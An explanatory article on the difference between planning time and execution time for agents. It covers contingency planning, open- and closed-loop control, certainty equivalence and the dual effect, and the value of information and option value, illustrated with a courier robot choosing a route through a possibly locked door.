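# Planning time and execution time: when an agent should predict whether a plan works and when it should wait and see

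## What is the difference between planning time and execution time?

Artificial intelligence, control theory, operations research and economics all study planning, which means choosing actions before carrying them out. In each field, planning time is the period in which an agent chooses what to do, using only what it knows so far. Execution time is the period in which the agent carries out the chosen actions and can observe their results. For example, a traveler is at planning time when they look up a train connection the evening before a trip, and at execution time when they read on the platform that the train is cancelled.

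During planning, an agent can only predict whether its plan will work, but during execution it can observe the results. Observation usually gives the better answer, but by then the agent has already spent time and may have done something it cannot undo. *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*, by the philosopher John Pollock, starts from Collins's 1987 remark that planning is deciding what to do in advance of when it can be done. Pollock adds that an agent does better to leave some decisions until execution, because they need knowledge it cannot have earlier.

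### Agents, states, actions and plans

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. A state is a description of the agent's world at one moment. *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a 1999 survey by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, uses the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and mail and tidies a laboratory. Each state records where the robot is, whether it is holding coffee, whether mail is waiting, and how tidy the laboratory is on a scale from 0 to 4. An action is something the agent does to change the state. Other changes, such as the arrival of new mail, happen without the agent, and the survey calls them exogenous events. A goal is a condition that the agent should bring about, such as the user having coffee.

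In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, a study of language models as planners, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) represent a planning problem as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, s₀, g⟩. S is the set of possible states, and A is the set of actions. T is the transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The initial state is s₀, and g is the goal condition. A solution is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₘ that leads from s₀, through repeated application of T, to a final state that satisfies g.

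That solution is the simplest kind of plan, a fixed sequence of actions. Plans can also branch. A contingency plan specifies different actions for different observations ("if the coffee machine is broken, go to the one downstairs"). A policy specifies an action for every situation, or every history of observations, that the agent may encounter.

### What the agent can know in each period

The tuple describes the whole problem, but the agent may have much less information. One of the test worlds that Huang and colleagues use is a grid of rooms with a coin in one of them. The model starts with the names of its own room and the coin's room, but no information about how the rooms connect. It has to find the connections by moving, and after each action it receives either a description of its new location or an error message if there was no way through. No amount of reasoning before the first move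 can reveal the floor plan, because the model has only the names of two rooms.

Everyday errands also have this feature. Georgeff and Lansky (1987) point out that in many domains an agent acquires much of its information about how to reach a goal on the way there, and give the example of getting from home to the airport. Before leaving home, the agent cannot know which queue will be shorter or whether a taxi will come past.

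Boutilier and colleagues define the *observable history* at a given step as the sequence of observations the agent has received and actions it has taken up to then. The agent's choice can depend only on that history. The true state of the world affects what an action will do, but it can affect the choice only through what the agent has observed. Before the first action, the history contains at most the initial observation. Each step of execution then adds an action and another observation. A decision made at planning time is therefore based on a shorter history than the same decision postponed to execution time.

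A longer history doesn't always make the agent certain, because an observation can be wrong and the agent has to be in the right place to make a useful one. For example, the office robot has a sensor for checking the mailbox. In the mailroom, the sensor reports mail with probability 0.92 when there is mail and 0.05 when there is none. Anywhere else, it always reports "no mail", which gives the robot no information about the mailbox.

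Planning time and execution time can also be interleaved, instead of forming two separate blocks of clock time. Nau's (2025) lecture slides for the textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, show a planning stage and an acting stage that alternate. In one example, a car import and export system modelled on the port of Bremen can plan the top level of the work (unload, unpack, store, await an order) beforehand, and it settles the rest during operation, based on current conditions. *Scalable Multiagent Coordination with Distributed Online Open Loop Planning* (2017) interleaves the two more tightly, with a fast planning loop inside a slow execution loop. On each turn of the slow loop, the agent senses the current state, simulates many candidate plans, and carries out the most promising action.

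Some researchers concluded from systems like these that the distinction is a mistake. *Planning in an Open World*, a 1989 conference paper by Marks, Hammond and Converse, draws this lesson from work on agents in fast-changing settings: "There isn't planning plus execution, there is one combined activity." That seems right as a description of how a busy agent spends its time, since planning and acting compete for the same minutes and have no clear boundary between them. But planning time and execution time still differ in what information the agent has. The agent makes each choice after some observations and before others, so one can always ask whether it would have chosen better a little later.

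### Open loop and closed loop

An agent acts open-loop when it carries out actions fixed in advance, regardless of what it could observe along the way. A toaster with a timer, for example, heats for two minutes whether the bread is frozen or already brown. Boutilier and colleagues describe the pure case as an agent with unreliable effectors and no sensors, which has to rely entirely on its predictive model to choose good actions before execution begins.

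A closed-loop agent chooses each action based on what it has observed so far, and it takes into account that it will observe more later. An agent can do the first without the second. Suppose it plans a fixed sequence of actions, performs the first one, observes the result, and then plans a new fixed sequence. It responds to what it observes, but it makes each plan without considering what it could learn along the way, so it has no reason to go somewhere just to learn something.

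The 2017 system mentioned above is mixed in this way. Its planner compares whole action sequences and stores no information about the states it simulates, so the paper calls the planning open-loop, even though the agent senses the world again before every action. The paper contrasts this with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of simulated futures and typically lets each choice depend on earlier states and actions. "Open-loop" can therefore describe either how an agent plans or how it behaves, and one can be open-loop when the other is not.

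### Projection, monitoring and replanning

Projection means predicting, before acting, what would happen if the agent carried out a plan. The survey *AI Planning* (Hendler, Tate and Drummond, 1990) describes the procedure that became standard with Strips, an early planning program. Strips represents each action with three lists. For picking up a block, the preconditions are that the block is on the table, the hand is empty, and nothing is on top of the block. The delete-list contains the facts that the action makes false, here the same three. The add-list contains the facts that it makes true, here that the hand is holding the block.

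To project a plan, the program checks the first action's preconditions against a description of the initial state. If they hold, it removes the facts in the action's delete-list from the description, adds those in its add-list, and moves on to the next action. If it reaches the end of the plan and the final description contains the goal, the plan is a solution. The program changes only the description and doesn't execute any of the actions. This procedure needs a single definite state to start from. According to *Practical Temporal Projection*, projecting one plan may produce an exponential number of possible outcomes when the agent does not know the state of the world.

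In execution monitoring, the agent checks whether its plan still works while it acts. Georgeff and Lansky describe how robots in the 1980s usually did this. The system called low-level routines to perform each action, checked whether they produced the intended effects, and returned control to the planner if they did not.

The planner then replans, which means it makes a new plan from the current situation after execution has begun. Hendler and colleagues describe a well-known demonstration with Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes through connected rooms. A program called Strips made the plans, and another called Planex monitored their execution. In a film of one run, Charley Rosen, the founder of the institute's AI laboratory, came in and moved the boxes. Planex recovered by using information that Strips had saved while making the plan.

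### The world and the robot's model of it

Shakey's plan was correct when Strips made it. The boxes were in the positions described until Rosen arrived. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, supplied terms for this kind of problem, using the work at the Stanford Research Institute as one of his cases. He distinguishes the external world from the robot's internal model of it, and an action, which interacts with the world, from the robot's description of that action. Such a description is usually called an *operator*, and the three lists for picking up a block are an example.

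When a robot pushes a box, it performs an action. Its motors turn, and the box slides or jams against the door frame. The operator for pushing is a few lines in the robot's memory which state that the box will be in the next room, whether or not it would actually jam. Applying operators to the model is called projection, and performing actions in the world is called execution. A plan can succeed in projection and fail in execution, and the robot cannot detect this from the model alone. This is why Munson requires a robot to monitor whether its plan is succeeding when its software cannot fully model the environment.

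A better model would not make the monitoring unnecessary, because engineering can remove only some of the obstacles to predicting what will happen. Sensors are limited, so the office robot cannot tell whether mail is waiting unless it goes to the mailroom. Things also change without the robot acting, and in this example mail arrives with probability 0.2 at any step. The robot's actions are unreliable too, and an attempt to move to the next room might fail one time in ten.

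The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of features the model records. Pollock gives a problem with 300 blocks, each of which is either on or off the table and either greasy or not. Those two features alone give 2⁶⁰⁰ states, about 10¹⁸⁰, and no agent could list them, let alone store a best action for each. A usable model therefore has to leave things out. People also write many of these models by hand, and Nau notes that the results take a lot of work to debug and are sensitive to their makers' assumptions. Marks and colleagues accordingly allow that a plan that looked correct can fail at execution either because the world has changed since planning or because the planner's knowledge was already wrong.

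### The assumptions of classical planning

For its first decades, research on planning mostly set these difficulties aside. What people now call classical planning rests on four assumptions.

- Actions are indivisible. Each one takes the world from one state to the next in a single jump, nothing that happens halfway through matters, and no two actions overlap.
- Effects are predictable. The action and the state in which the agent performs it determine the result completely.
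- The agent has full knowledge of the starting state, and of what its own actions do.
- Nothing changes except through the agent. There are no other agents, and a box stays where the robot left it.

Marks and colleagues note that the same tradition also assumes that the time an agent spends planning doesn't reduce the time it has to act. They defend the researchers who made these simplifications, arguing that they knowingly left out real-world difficulties in order to get started at all. Students still start with these simplifications. Nau, for example, introduces classical planning with a finite, static world, a single actor, no concurrent actions, no explicit time and no uncertainty.

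People occasionally build an environment where these assumptions are nearly true. Nau's example is the warehouse system of Kiva, now part of Amazon Robotics. Its robots follow bar-code stickers on the floor, slide under a portable shelving unit, lift it and carry it to a human worker. The engineers made the floor predictable, so the planning software can ignore how the robot carries out each action.

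### A courier robot and a door

Suppose a courier robot has to take a parcel across a building and can go two ways. The long way takes 10 minutes and is always open. The short way takes 4 minutes but goes through a door, which the robot reaches after 2 minutes. The door is open with probability 0.7 and otherwise locked. The robot knows this probability when it plans, but it can find out whether the door is open only by going there.

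If the robot finds the door locked, it can walk back and take the long way, for a total of 14 minutes. If it follows the short-way plan without responding to the locked door, the delivery fails. The failure counts as 24 minutes, a figure assumed so that failed and slow deliveries can be compared.

| What the robot does | Door open | Door locked |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the long way | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
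| Takes the short way blindly | 4 minutes | 24 minutes (failure) |
| Goes to the door, turns back if it is locked | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |

Taking the long way and taking the short way blindly are both open-loop plans. Going to the door and turning back if necessary is a contingency plan, with one branch for each thing the robot might see.

The example drops only one of the four classical assumptions, full knowledge of the starting state. Each step the robot takes has a predictable effect, and nobody locks or unlocks the door during the trip. According to Pollock, the earliest research on contingency planning covered only this case, where the initial conditions are the only source of uncertainty. At planning time, the robot can use the 0.7 in its calculations, but it cannot work out which column of the table it is in.

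## Why does the difference disappear when everything is certain?

The courier robot has to go to the door because it does not know whether the door is open. If it knew, it would learn nothing new by going there. Likewise, an agent learns nothing new by acting in any planning problem, however long, if it knows the starting state and can predict the effect of every action. The best fixed list of actions then does exactly as well as the best policy, so the agent loses nothing by deciding everything at planning time.

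### The proof

Take a starting state s₀ and a transition function T, as before, and add a function O that gives the sensor reading in each state. The agent knows all three. Let π be any policy, with any number of branches.

1. Before the first action, the history contains only the reading o₀ = O(s₀). The policy gives one action for that history, a₀.
2. That action leads to one state, s₁ = T(s₀, a₀), and in that state the sensors give one reading, o₁ = O(s₁).
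3. The history is now o₀, a₀, o₁, and the policy again gives one action for it, a₁. Repeating these steps to the end produces a single sequence of actions, states and readings.
4. Now write down only the actions, and carry them out from s₀ with the sensors switched off. The first action starts from the same state as before, so it leads to the same s₁. The second then leads to the same s₂, and so on to the end.

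Every policy therefore has a fixed list that gives the same result. A list is itself a policy, one that ignores the readings, so the best list and the best policy are equally good. The agent can also get every reading in advance by working through steps 1 to 3 before it moves.

Control engineers use the same fact. Athans (1972), in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*, a tutorial for economists, begins by pretending that there are no disturbances, inputs take effect exactly as commanded, measurements are perfect, and the designer knows the system and all its parameters exactly. The designer can then compute, from the current state and a sequence of inputs, exactly which states and measurements will follow.

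The proof doesn't require perfect measurements. Suppose the sensor is noisy, but the agent still knows the starting state and the effects of its actions. A policy that reacts to the noise will produce different lists of actions on different runs. Its expected result is an average of those lists' results, and the best list does at least as well as that average.

Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out a practical use of this result in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*. Researchers need a benchmark when they test a learning algorithm, and the best closed-loop policy is often too hard to compute. If the state changes deterministically, they can use the best fixed sequence of actions instead.

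In the courier example, certainty gives two separate problems, one for each state of the door.

| | Door certainly open | Door certainly locked |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed plan | Short way, 4 minutes | Long way, 10 minutes |
| Best policy | Short way, 4 minutes | Long way, 10 minutes |
| Go to the door, turn back if it is locked | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |

If the robot is certain that the door is locked, the contingency plan becomes a fixed sequence of walking to the door, walking back and taking the long way. The robot spends four extra minutes checking something it already knew. If it knows only that the door is open with probability 0.7, the same plan is the fastest of the three on average, taking 7 minutes compared with 10 for each of the others.

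### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

The original courier example drops only the assumption that the starting state is known, which is enough to make looking at the door informative. But an informative observation isn't always useful. If the long way took 3 minutes, the robot would take it whatever the state of the door.

Now suppose the robot knows its starting situation but can't predict exactly what its actions will do. It knows that the door is locked, and it has a key card that opens the door nine times out of ten. Each swipe takes a minute, and a second swipe does no harm. The fixed plan "swipe twice, then go through" succeeds with probability 0.99 and always takes two minutes of swiping. A robot that checks the door after the first swipe, and swipes again only if necessary, has the same chance of success but spends only 1.1 minutes swiping on average. The fixed plan therefore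 nearly always works, though it takes an average of 0.9 minutes longer. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that an agent facing uncertainty cannot just plan a fixed sequence of steps.

The classical assumption that nothing changes except through the agent is stronger than necessary, because it is enough that the agent can predict the changes. Suppose a caretaker locks the door at exactly six every evening, and the robot knows this and has a clock. The robot can include the locking in its transition function even though it did not cause it, and the proof still holds. Athans similarly lets the equations of the system depend on time, so that they include any outside influence the designer knows about. If the caretaker instead comes at some point between five and seven, a door that was open when the robot set off may be locked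 when it arrives, so the robot can learn something by looking.

The last assumption is that the model is correct. Suppose the robot's floor plan shows a door that builders walled up last week. The robot is certain about the start, the effects and the absence of outside events, but it is wrong. It calculates that looking at the door is worthless, because it expects to see an open door with probability 1. Yet looking is the only way it could find out about the wall. An agent cannot use a model to calculate the value of checking that model, so it needs another reason to keep observing, such as a record of past models that turned out wrong.

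Athans discusses a milder and more common form of this problem, in which the model is only approximate. Even if the physical process is deterministic and the sensors measure the whole state exactly, the approximations are a source of uncertainty, so the designer ends up with much the same structure as for a system with random disturbances. A controller that applies only the precomputed inputs will miss its target. Athans keeps those inputs as a baseline and, at every step, adds a correction based on how far the estimated state is from the intended one.

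### What remains under certainty

Even with all four assumptions in place, planning takes time. Benton, Do and Ruml (2007), in *A Simple Testbed for On-line Planning*, note that an offline planner, which finishes before execution begins, can assume that the world stops while it works. In the first of their two invented examples, an optimal planner needs 10 seconds to find a plan that takes 2 seconds to carry out, and a cruder planner needs 0.1 seconds to find a plan that takes 4. The cruder planner finishes after 4.1 seconds in total and the optimal one after 12. In the second, the planning times are the same, but the optimal plan takes 100 seconds to carry out and the cruder one takes 200, so the optimal planner finishes about 90 seconds sooner.

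The delay can also make a correct plan fail. Suppose the caretaker locks the door at six, and the robot starts planning at three minutes to six. It needs two minutes to reach the door. If it plans for more than a minute, it will find the door locked and be unable to take the short way, although it could have predicted everything that happened. Planners with a deadline have to account for their own running time.

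The proof also assumes that the agent can finish its calculations. A wiring diagram determines which of forty switches controls a lamp, but tracing the wire might take an hour, and trying the switches takes a minute. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from trying them, because the answer follows from the diagram, but a person or computer with limited time would. Pollock's problem has 2⁶⁰⁰ states, which makes a complete calculation impossible even when every fact is available. So even in a fully known and predictable world, an agent may do better by looking as it goes, because it could not work out the best list of actions beforehand. The fully observed control condition in Huang and colleagues' 2026 study is useful because any benefit from looking there must come from the limits of the model's own reasoning.

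### Certainty equivalence

In linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, which are well studied in control theory, the world is uncertain but the agent can calculate its actions almost as if it were certain. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus a random disturbance. The agent's penalty grows with the square of the deviation from the target and with the square of the control effort. The disturbances and sensor errors are normally distributed.

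van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, credit the idea to Simon and Theil and give it an exact definition. First, work out the best action for each possible course of the random events, as if the agent knew that course. Then average those actions over the possibilities that remain, given what the agent has observed. If the resulting rule is optimal, the problem has the *certainty equivalence* property. They prove that the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem has it.

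Van de Water and Willems reject replacing every random quantity by its mean and solving the resulting problem, because the answer can depend on how one writes the equations. Suppose a quantity is 0 or 4 with equal probability. Its mean is 2. But one can also describe it as the square of a number that is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The mean of that number is 1, and its square is 1. The same system therefore has two different certain versions, one in which the quantity is 2 and one in which it is 1.

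Here is the one-dimensional case. A robot has to follow a line painted on a warehouse floor, and xₜ is its distance from the line at step t. It steers by an amount uₜ and receives a sensor reading yₜ:

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b·uₜ + wₜ

yₜ = xₜ + zₜ

The disturbance wₜ and the sensor error zₜ are independent and have mean zero. The robot minimizes the expected sum of q·xₜ² + r·uₜ² over all steps up to the last one, T. The best rule is

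uₜ = −kₜ·x̂ₜ, where kₜ = a·b·Pₜ₊₁ / (r + b²·Pₜ₊₁)

Here x̂ₜ is the robot's best estimate of its position, meaning the mean of xₜ given everything it has observed so far. The number Pₜ measures how costly a deviation at step t will turn out to be. The designer computes it backwards from the end, starting from zero after the last step:

Pₜ = q + a²·r·Pₜ₊₁ / (r + b²·Pₜ₊₁)

If a, b, q and r are all 1 and the end is far away, P settles at about 1.618 and k at about 0.618. A robot that estimates it is 10 cm to the right of the line steers 6.2 cm to the left. It would do the same if it knew for certain that it was 10 cm to the right, because the formulas for k and P don't include the size of the disturbances or the quality of the sensor.

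The difference disappears because xₜ is squared. If the robot's estimate has an error variance of σ², the expected value of xₜ² is x̂ₜ² + σ². Steering changes x̂ₜ² but, in this family of problems, cannot change σ², so σ² adds the same amount to every option's total and does not affect which option is best.

### Why the robot still has to look

The robot still needs its sensor during execution, so this is not another case of the collapse. The formula for k is ready at planning time, but the estimate x̂ₜ depends on readings that the robot does not have yet. After each reading, the robot corrects its predicted position by a fraction of the difference between the reading and the prediction. The fraction is larger when the prediction is uncertain and smaller when the sensor is poor.

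Maynard-Zhang and colleagues compare the certainty-equivalent rule with the best open-loop plan. Both multiply a position by the same kₜ, but the open-loop plan uses the position predicted before the start, while the certainty-equivalent rule uses the current estimate. If there are no disturbances and the robot knows where it starts, the two positions are identical at every step, so both methods choose the same actions. With disturbances, the positions diverge.

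In the warehouse, a robot that starts on the line predicts that it will stay there, so its best open-loop plan is to go straight ahead. If each step pushes it sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 cm, its distance from the line after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 10 cm. A robot that has an exact sensor and follows the rule above keeps that standard deviation to about 1.1 cm. For systems that settle down when left alone, Maynard-Zhang and colleagues prove that the total cost advantage of the certainty-equivalent rule over the best open-loop plan grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, apart from degenerate cases. Nothing pulls the warehouse robot back to its line, so the rule's advantage grows even faster there.

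The agent can safely ignore the effect of its actions on what it will learn. At planning time it can compute how accurate its estimates will be at each later step, and its actions won't change that accuracy. An agent that makes a fixed plan, carries out one step, looks, and makes a new fixed plan is therefore optimal here, although in general such an agent misses chances to learn. Athans recommends building controllers this way for practical reasons. Computing an optimal policy for a realistic uncertain system needed far more computer memory than existed in 1972, but engineers could compute the gains and the estimator in advance and leave very little work for execution time.

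### Where certainty equivalence fails

The argument from squares works only if the cost is quadratic. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) covers controllers that use an exponential of the quadratic cost to give extra weight to very costly outcomes. For these controllers, the best gain depends on the size of the disturbances, so the designer has to recompute it whenever the disturbances change.

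Certainty equivalence also requires linear dynamics, and a door that is either open or locked is not linear. Suppose the courier's door is open with probability 0.6. The route through it takes 4 minutes if the door is open and 22 if it is locked, because of a one-way corridor. The long way takes 10. A robot that treats the most likely state as the truth assumes the door is open and takes the first route, which averages 11.2 minutes, because it ignores how much time it would lose if its guess was wrong. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) derives upper limits on this kind of loss for nonlinear systems whose cost functions and dynamics are smooth in a suitable sense.

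The standard theorem also assumes a single agent that remembers all its observations. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, constructed a problem with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, but with two controllers that do not share their observations. The first observes a number exactly and can change it, with a penalty for doing so. The second observes the result through noise and has to cancel it as well as it can. In the case he analyzes, where the penalty is small but the number is typically large, the best pair of linear rules has a cost close to 1, while Witsenhausen found a nonlinear pair with a cost close to 0.40. In the nonlinear pair, the first controller moves every positive number to one fixed value and every negative number to the negative of that value. The two values are so far apart that the second controller can almost always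 tell which one it is observing. The first controller's action therefore works as a message to the second, which a single agent that remembers all its observations would not need.

The remaining failure, which is the most relevant to planning and execution, arises when the agent's actions affect how much it will learn. Control theorists call this the dual effect. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives a small example with a sensor whose error variance is 1 + x², where x is the agent's position. An agent at position 0 can stay or move to position 2, and in both cases its prediction has a variance of 2. If it stays, the next reading gets a weight of 2/3 and supplies about 0.55 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If it moves, the weight falls to 2/7 and the information to about 0.17 nats.

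Bar-Shalom and Tse argued in 1974 that, for linear systems with quadratic cost, certainty equivalence holds if and only if actions have no effect on the accuracy of the estimates (no dual effect). The absence of a dual effect is sufficient for certainty equivalence but not necessary. Derpich and Yüksel later found an error in the claim that it is necessary and gave a counterexample in which actions affect the accuracy and certainty equivalence still holds, according to Corva and to Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*.

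Wang and colleagues study a simple system with a dual effect. The agent applies an input u and observes θ·u plus noise of variance 1, where θ is a fixed number it does not know. If its uncertainty about θ has variance P, the variance after the observation is P / (1 + P·u²). Starting from P = 1, the agent learns nothing from an input of 0, while an input of 1 halves the variance and an input of 3 reduces it to a tenth. A certainty-equivalent agent picks the input that would be best if its current estimate of θ were correct, without considering how much it will learn.

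In the system that Maynard-Zhang and colleagues analyze, a certainty-equivalent agent can stop learning. Each reading is proportional to the action times the state, plus noise. When the agent's estimate of the state is zero, its action is zero, so the reading is pure noise and the estimate stays at zero. Although the agent observes at every step, it does no better than an open-loop plan. Even if the agent starts from another estimate, its estimates shrink towards zero when the readings are not informative enough, and its total advantage over the open-loop plan stays below a fixed limit however long the run.

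Maynard-Zhang and colleagues therefore add a probe. Their policy follows the certainty-equivalent rule but gives the system an extra push when the estimate is near zero, the uncertainty is high, and it has not probed recently. Each push carries an immediate penalty but makes the next reading informative. For a middle range of sensor quality, they prove that this policy's advantage over the open-loop plan, which is made entirely in advance, grows in proportion to the length of the run, while the certainty-equivalent rule's advantage stays bounded. When sensing is sufficiently poor, even the optimal policy's advantage over the open-loop plan is bounded.

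## What is it worth to wait and see whether a plan works?

An exact sensor kept the warehouse robot close to its line, but a courier lost four minutes checking a door it already knew was locked. An agent can work out at planning time whether an observation is likely to help by calculating the *value of observing*, which is the expected result of the best choice made after the observation minus the expected result of the best choice made before it.

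Write a for a choice, U(a) for its result and o for what the agent might observe. Then

value of observing = E[ maxₐ E[U(a) | o] ] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

For the first term, the agent finds the best choice after each possible observation and averages the results, weighted by how likely each observation is. For the second term, it finds the single choice that does best on average. Both terms use only the agent's present probabilities, so it can calculate them before observing anything. If the results are quantities to minimize, such as minutes, the agent takes minimums and subtracts the first term from the second.

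### The courier's calculation

Let p be the probability that the courier's door is open. If the courier takes the short way without first checking the door, the trip takes an average of 4p + 24(1 − p) = 24 − 20p minutes. At p = 0.7, this equals the 10 minutes of the long way.

Suppose a caretaker tells the robot whether the door is open or locked before it leaves. The robot takes the short way if the door is open and the long way if it is locked, which averages 10 − 6p minutes, or 5.8 at p = 0.7. Knowing this in advance saves 4.2 minutes on average. If the robot has to walk to the door to find out, it averages 14 − 10p minutes, or 7.0, and saves only 3. The difference is 1.2 minutes because three times in ten the robot walks two minutes to a locked door and two minutes back.

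| Probability that the door is open | Best blind plan | Best plan if the robot can look at the door | Saved by looking | Saved by knowing before departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Looking at the door saves nothing up to p = 0.4. Going to look at p = 0.2 would average 12 minutes, so the robot takes the long way. Between 0.4 and 0.7 looking saves 10p − 4 minutes, and above 0.7 it saves 10 − 10p, which falls to zero when the door is certainly open. The robot is most uncertain about the door at p = 0.5, but looking saves three times as much at 0.7, because there the two plans that don't involve looking take equally long on average and the robot has the least reason to prefer either.

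### Why free information cannot hurt

Knowing the state of the door before departure never makes the robot's expected time longer. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, free information never makes the expected result of a decision worse. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and the question it answers. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should bet on a horse using all the available evidence. He was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. On that view, the horse's chances given only the name of its jockey are as correct as its chances given everything known about the race.

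The proof takes a few lines. Let f(a, o) be the probability of observation o times the expected result of choice a after o. The expected result of a choice is the sum of f(a, o) over all the observations. An agent that chooses without observing gets the largest such sum. An agent that observes first can pick a different choice for each o, so it gets the sum of the largest terms:

Σₒ maxₐ f(a, o) ≥ maxₐ Σₒ f(a, o)

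To see why, let a* be the best blind choice. After every observation, a* is still available, so the best choice is at least as good as a*. Adding up over the observations gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only if the same choice is best after every observation that might occur.

Several people had the idea before Good. According to Torsell, the logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, Frank Ramsey left an unpublished proof, and L. J. Savage included one in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

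Skyrms shows the same result as a graph in *The Value of Knowledge*. In the courier example, the expected time for the best blind plan stays at 10 minutes until p = 0.7, then falls in a straight line to 4 minutes at p = 1. With advance knowledge, the expected time falls in a straight line from 10 minutes at p = 0 to 4 minutes at p = 1. This second line is never above the first, and the vertical distance between them is the expected time saved by knowing in advance.

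Skyrms lists several conditions that the theorem requires. The observation must not change the facts or the available choices. His example of a violation comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. The agent must also expect to revise its probabilities correctly and then choose well, because someone who always picks the worst option given the evidence has no reason to want evidence.

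Skyrms also shows that the theorem can fail in evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news would be that one had done it. In Newcomb's problem, a subject can take a closed box alone or also take a second box, which visibly contains a thousand dollars. A tester has put a million dollars in the closed box only if a psychological test predicted that the subject would take it alone. If the tester first offers a free look inside the closed box, an evidential decision theorist refuses. The theorist expects to take both boxes after seeing the contents, whatever they are, and taking both is a sign that the million isn't there.

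The observation doesn't have to be conclusive. Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves that covers glimpses and hunches that make something more probable without settling it. The proof only requires that the agent's present probability equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have afterwards.

Good added the condition that observing must use negligible resources. The theorem applies once the courier robot is at the door, because looking at the lock takes almost no time or energy. Walking there takes more of both, so the robot should sometimes not go. Even quick checks can add up if an agent makes many of them during one plan.

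### Timing, relevance and remaining alternatives

Suppose that a one-way gate closes behind the robot, so that it cannot walk back from the door. It still sees whether the door is locked but can no longer act on what it sees. Going to the door now takes 24 − 20p minutes on average, the same as if the robot had gone blindly, so seeing the lock saves no time. Hearing from the caretaker before departure still saves 4.2 minutes at p = 0.7. Knowing whether the door is locked is therefore worth 4.2, 3 or 0 minutes, depending on when the robot finds out and which alternatives remain.

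News can also be useless even when it arrives in time. Suppose the door is open nine days out of ten, and a colleague who is right three times out of four calls to say it is locked. The robot should lower its probability that the door is open to 0.75. Even the blind short way then averages 9 minutes, which beats 10. The robot would take the short way whatever the colleague said, so the call is worth nothing.

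A fairly reliable source can lose most of its value if a better observation will follow. Suppose p is again 0.7 and the robot can call a colleague who is right four times in five. The call reduces the average time from 10 minutes to about 7.5 for a robot that cannot walk back, but only from 7.0 to about 6.9 for one that can, because that robot will see the door anyway. An agent that evaluates each source separately and adds up the results will therefore spend too much time gathering information.

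The robot can also stand still and wait for the caretaker to phone. If the call will come in w minutes, with information that is certain to be correct, waiting gives an average of 5.8 + w minutes. A robot that can walk back should wait only if w is less than 1.2, because it can average 7.0 minutes by leaving at once. A robot that cannot walk back should wait up to 4.2 minutes, three and a half times as long.

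### Irreversible choices and the cost of delay

Economists studied this effect of irreversibility in decisions about land and factories. In 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Arrow and Fisher, and a separate paper by Claude Henry argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues keeping a natural area intact when more information about its worth is expected. A developer who waits can still clear a forest next year, but nobody can bring back the original forest once it is cleared.

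The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a handbook chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example of deciding whether to clear a forest. Keeping the forest for good yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later yields 140. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two cases are equally likely. Deciding now to keep the forest for good is then worth 190 on average, while waiting, and clearing it later only if it proves to have little value, is worth 230. Clearing it immediately is justified only if that yields more than 230. If it yields 210, clearing immediately passes the usual comparison with permanent preservation, but waiting is still better.

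Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the extra value as

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Here θ stands for the unknown facts, B₂(0, θ) is the later benefit of leaving the land alone, and B₂(1, θ) is the later benefit of developing it. This is the value of observing for someone who has not yet developed the land. It cannot be negative, for the same reason as in Good's proof, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, left this value out by replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages.

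Waiting usually has a drawback too. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, considers a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price is equally likely to rise to $150 or fall to $50, and it will stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent, and the factory can't be resold. Building now yields an expected profit of $300 in today's money. Waiting a year means giving up the first $100 sale, but building only if the price has risen yields an expected $386, so being able to wait is worth $86 to the firm.

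The $86 is the net of one loss and two gains. By waiting, the firm gives up this year's widget, worth $100. It saves about $73 by paying for the factory a year later. It also avoids building when the price has fallen, which is worth about $114 on average and is the only gain that comes from observing the price.

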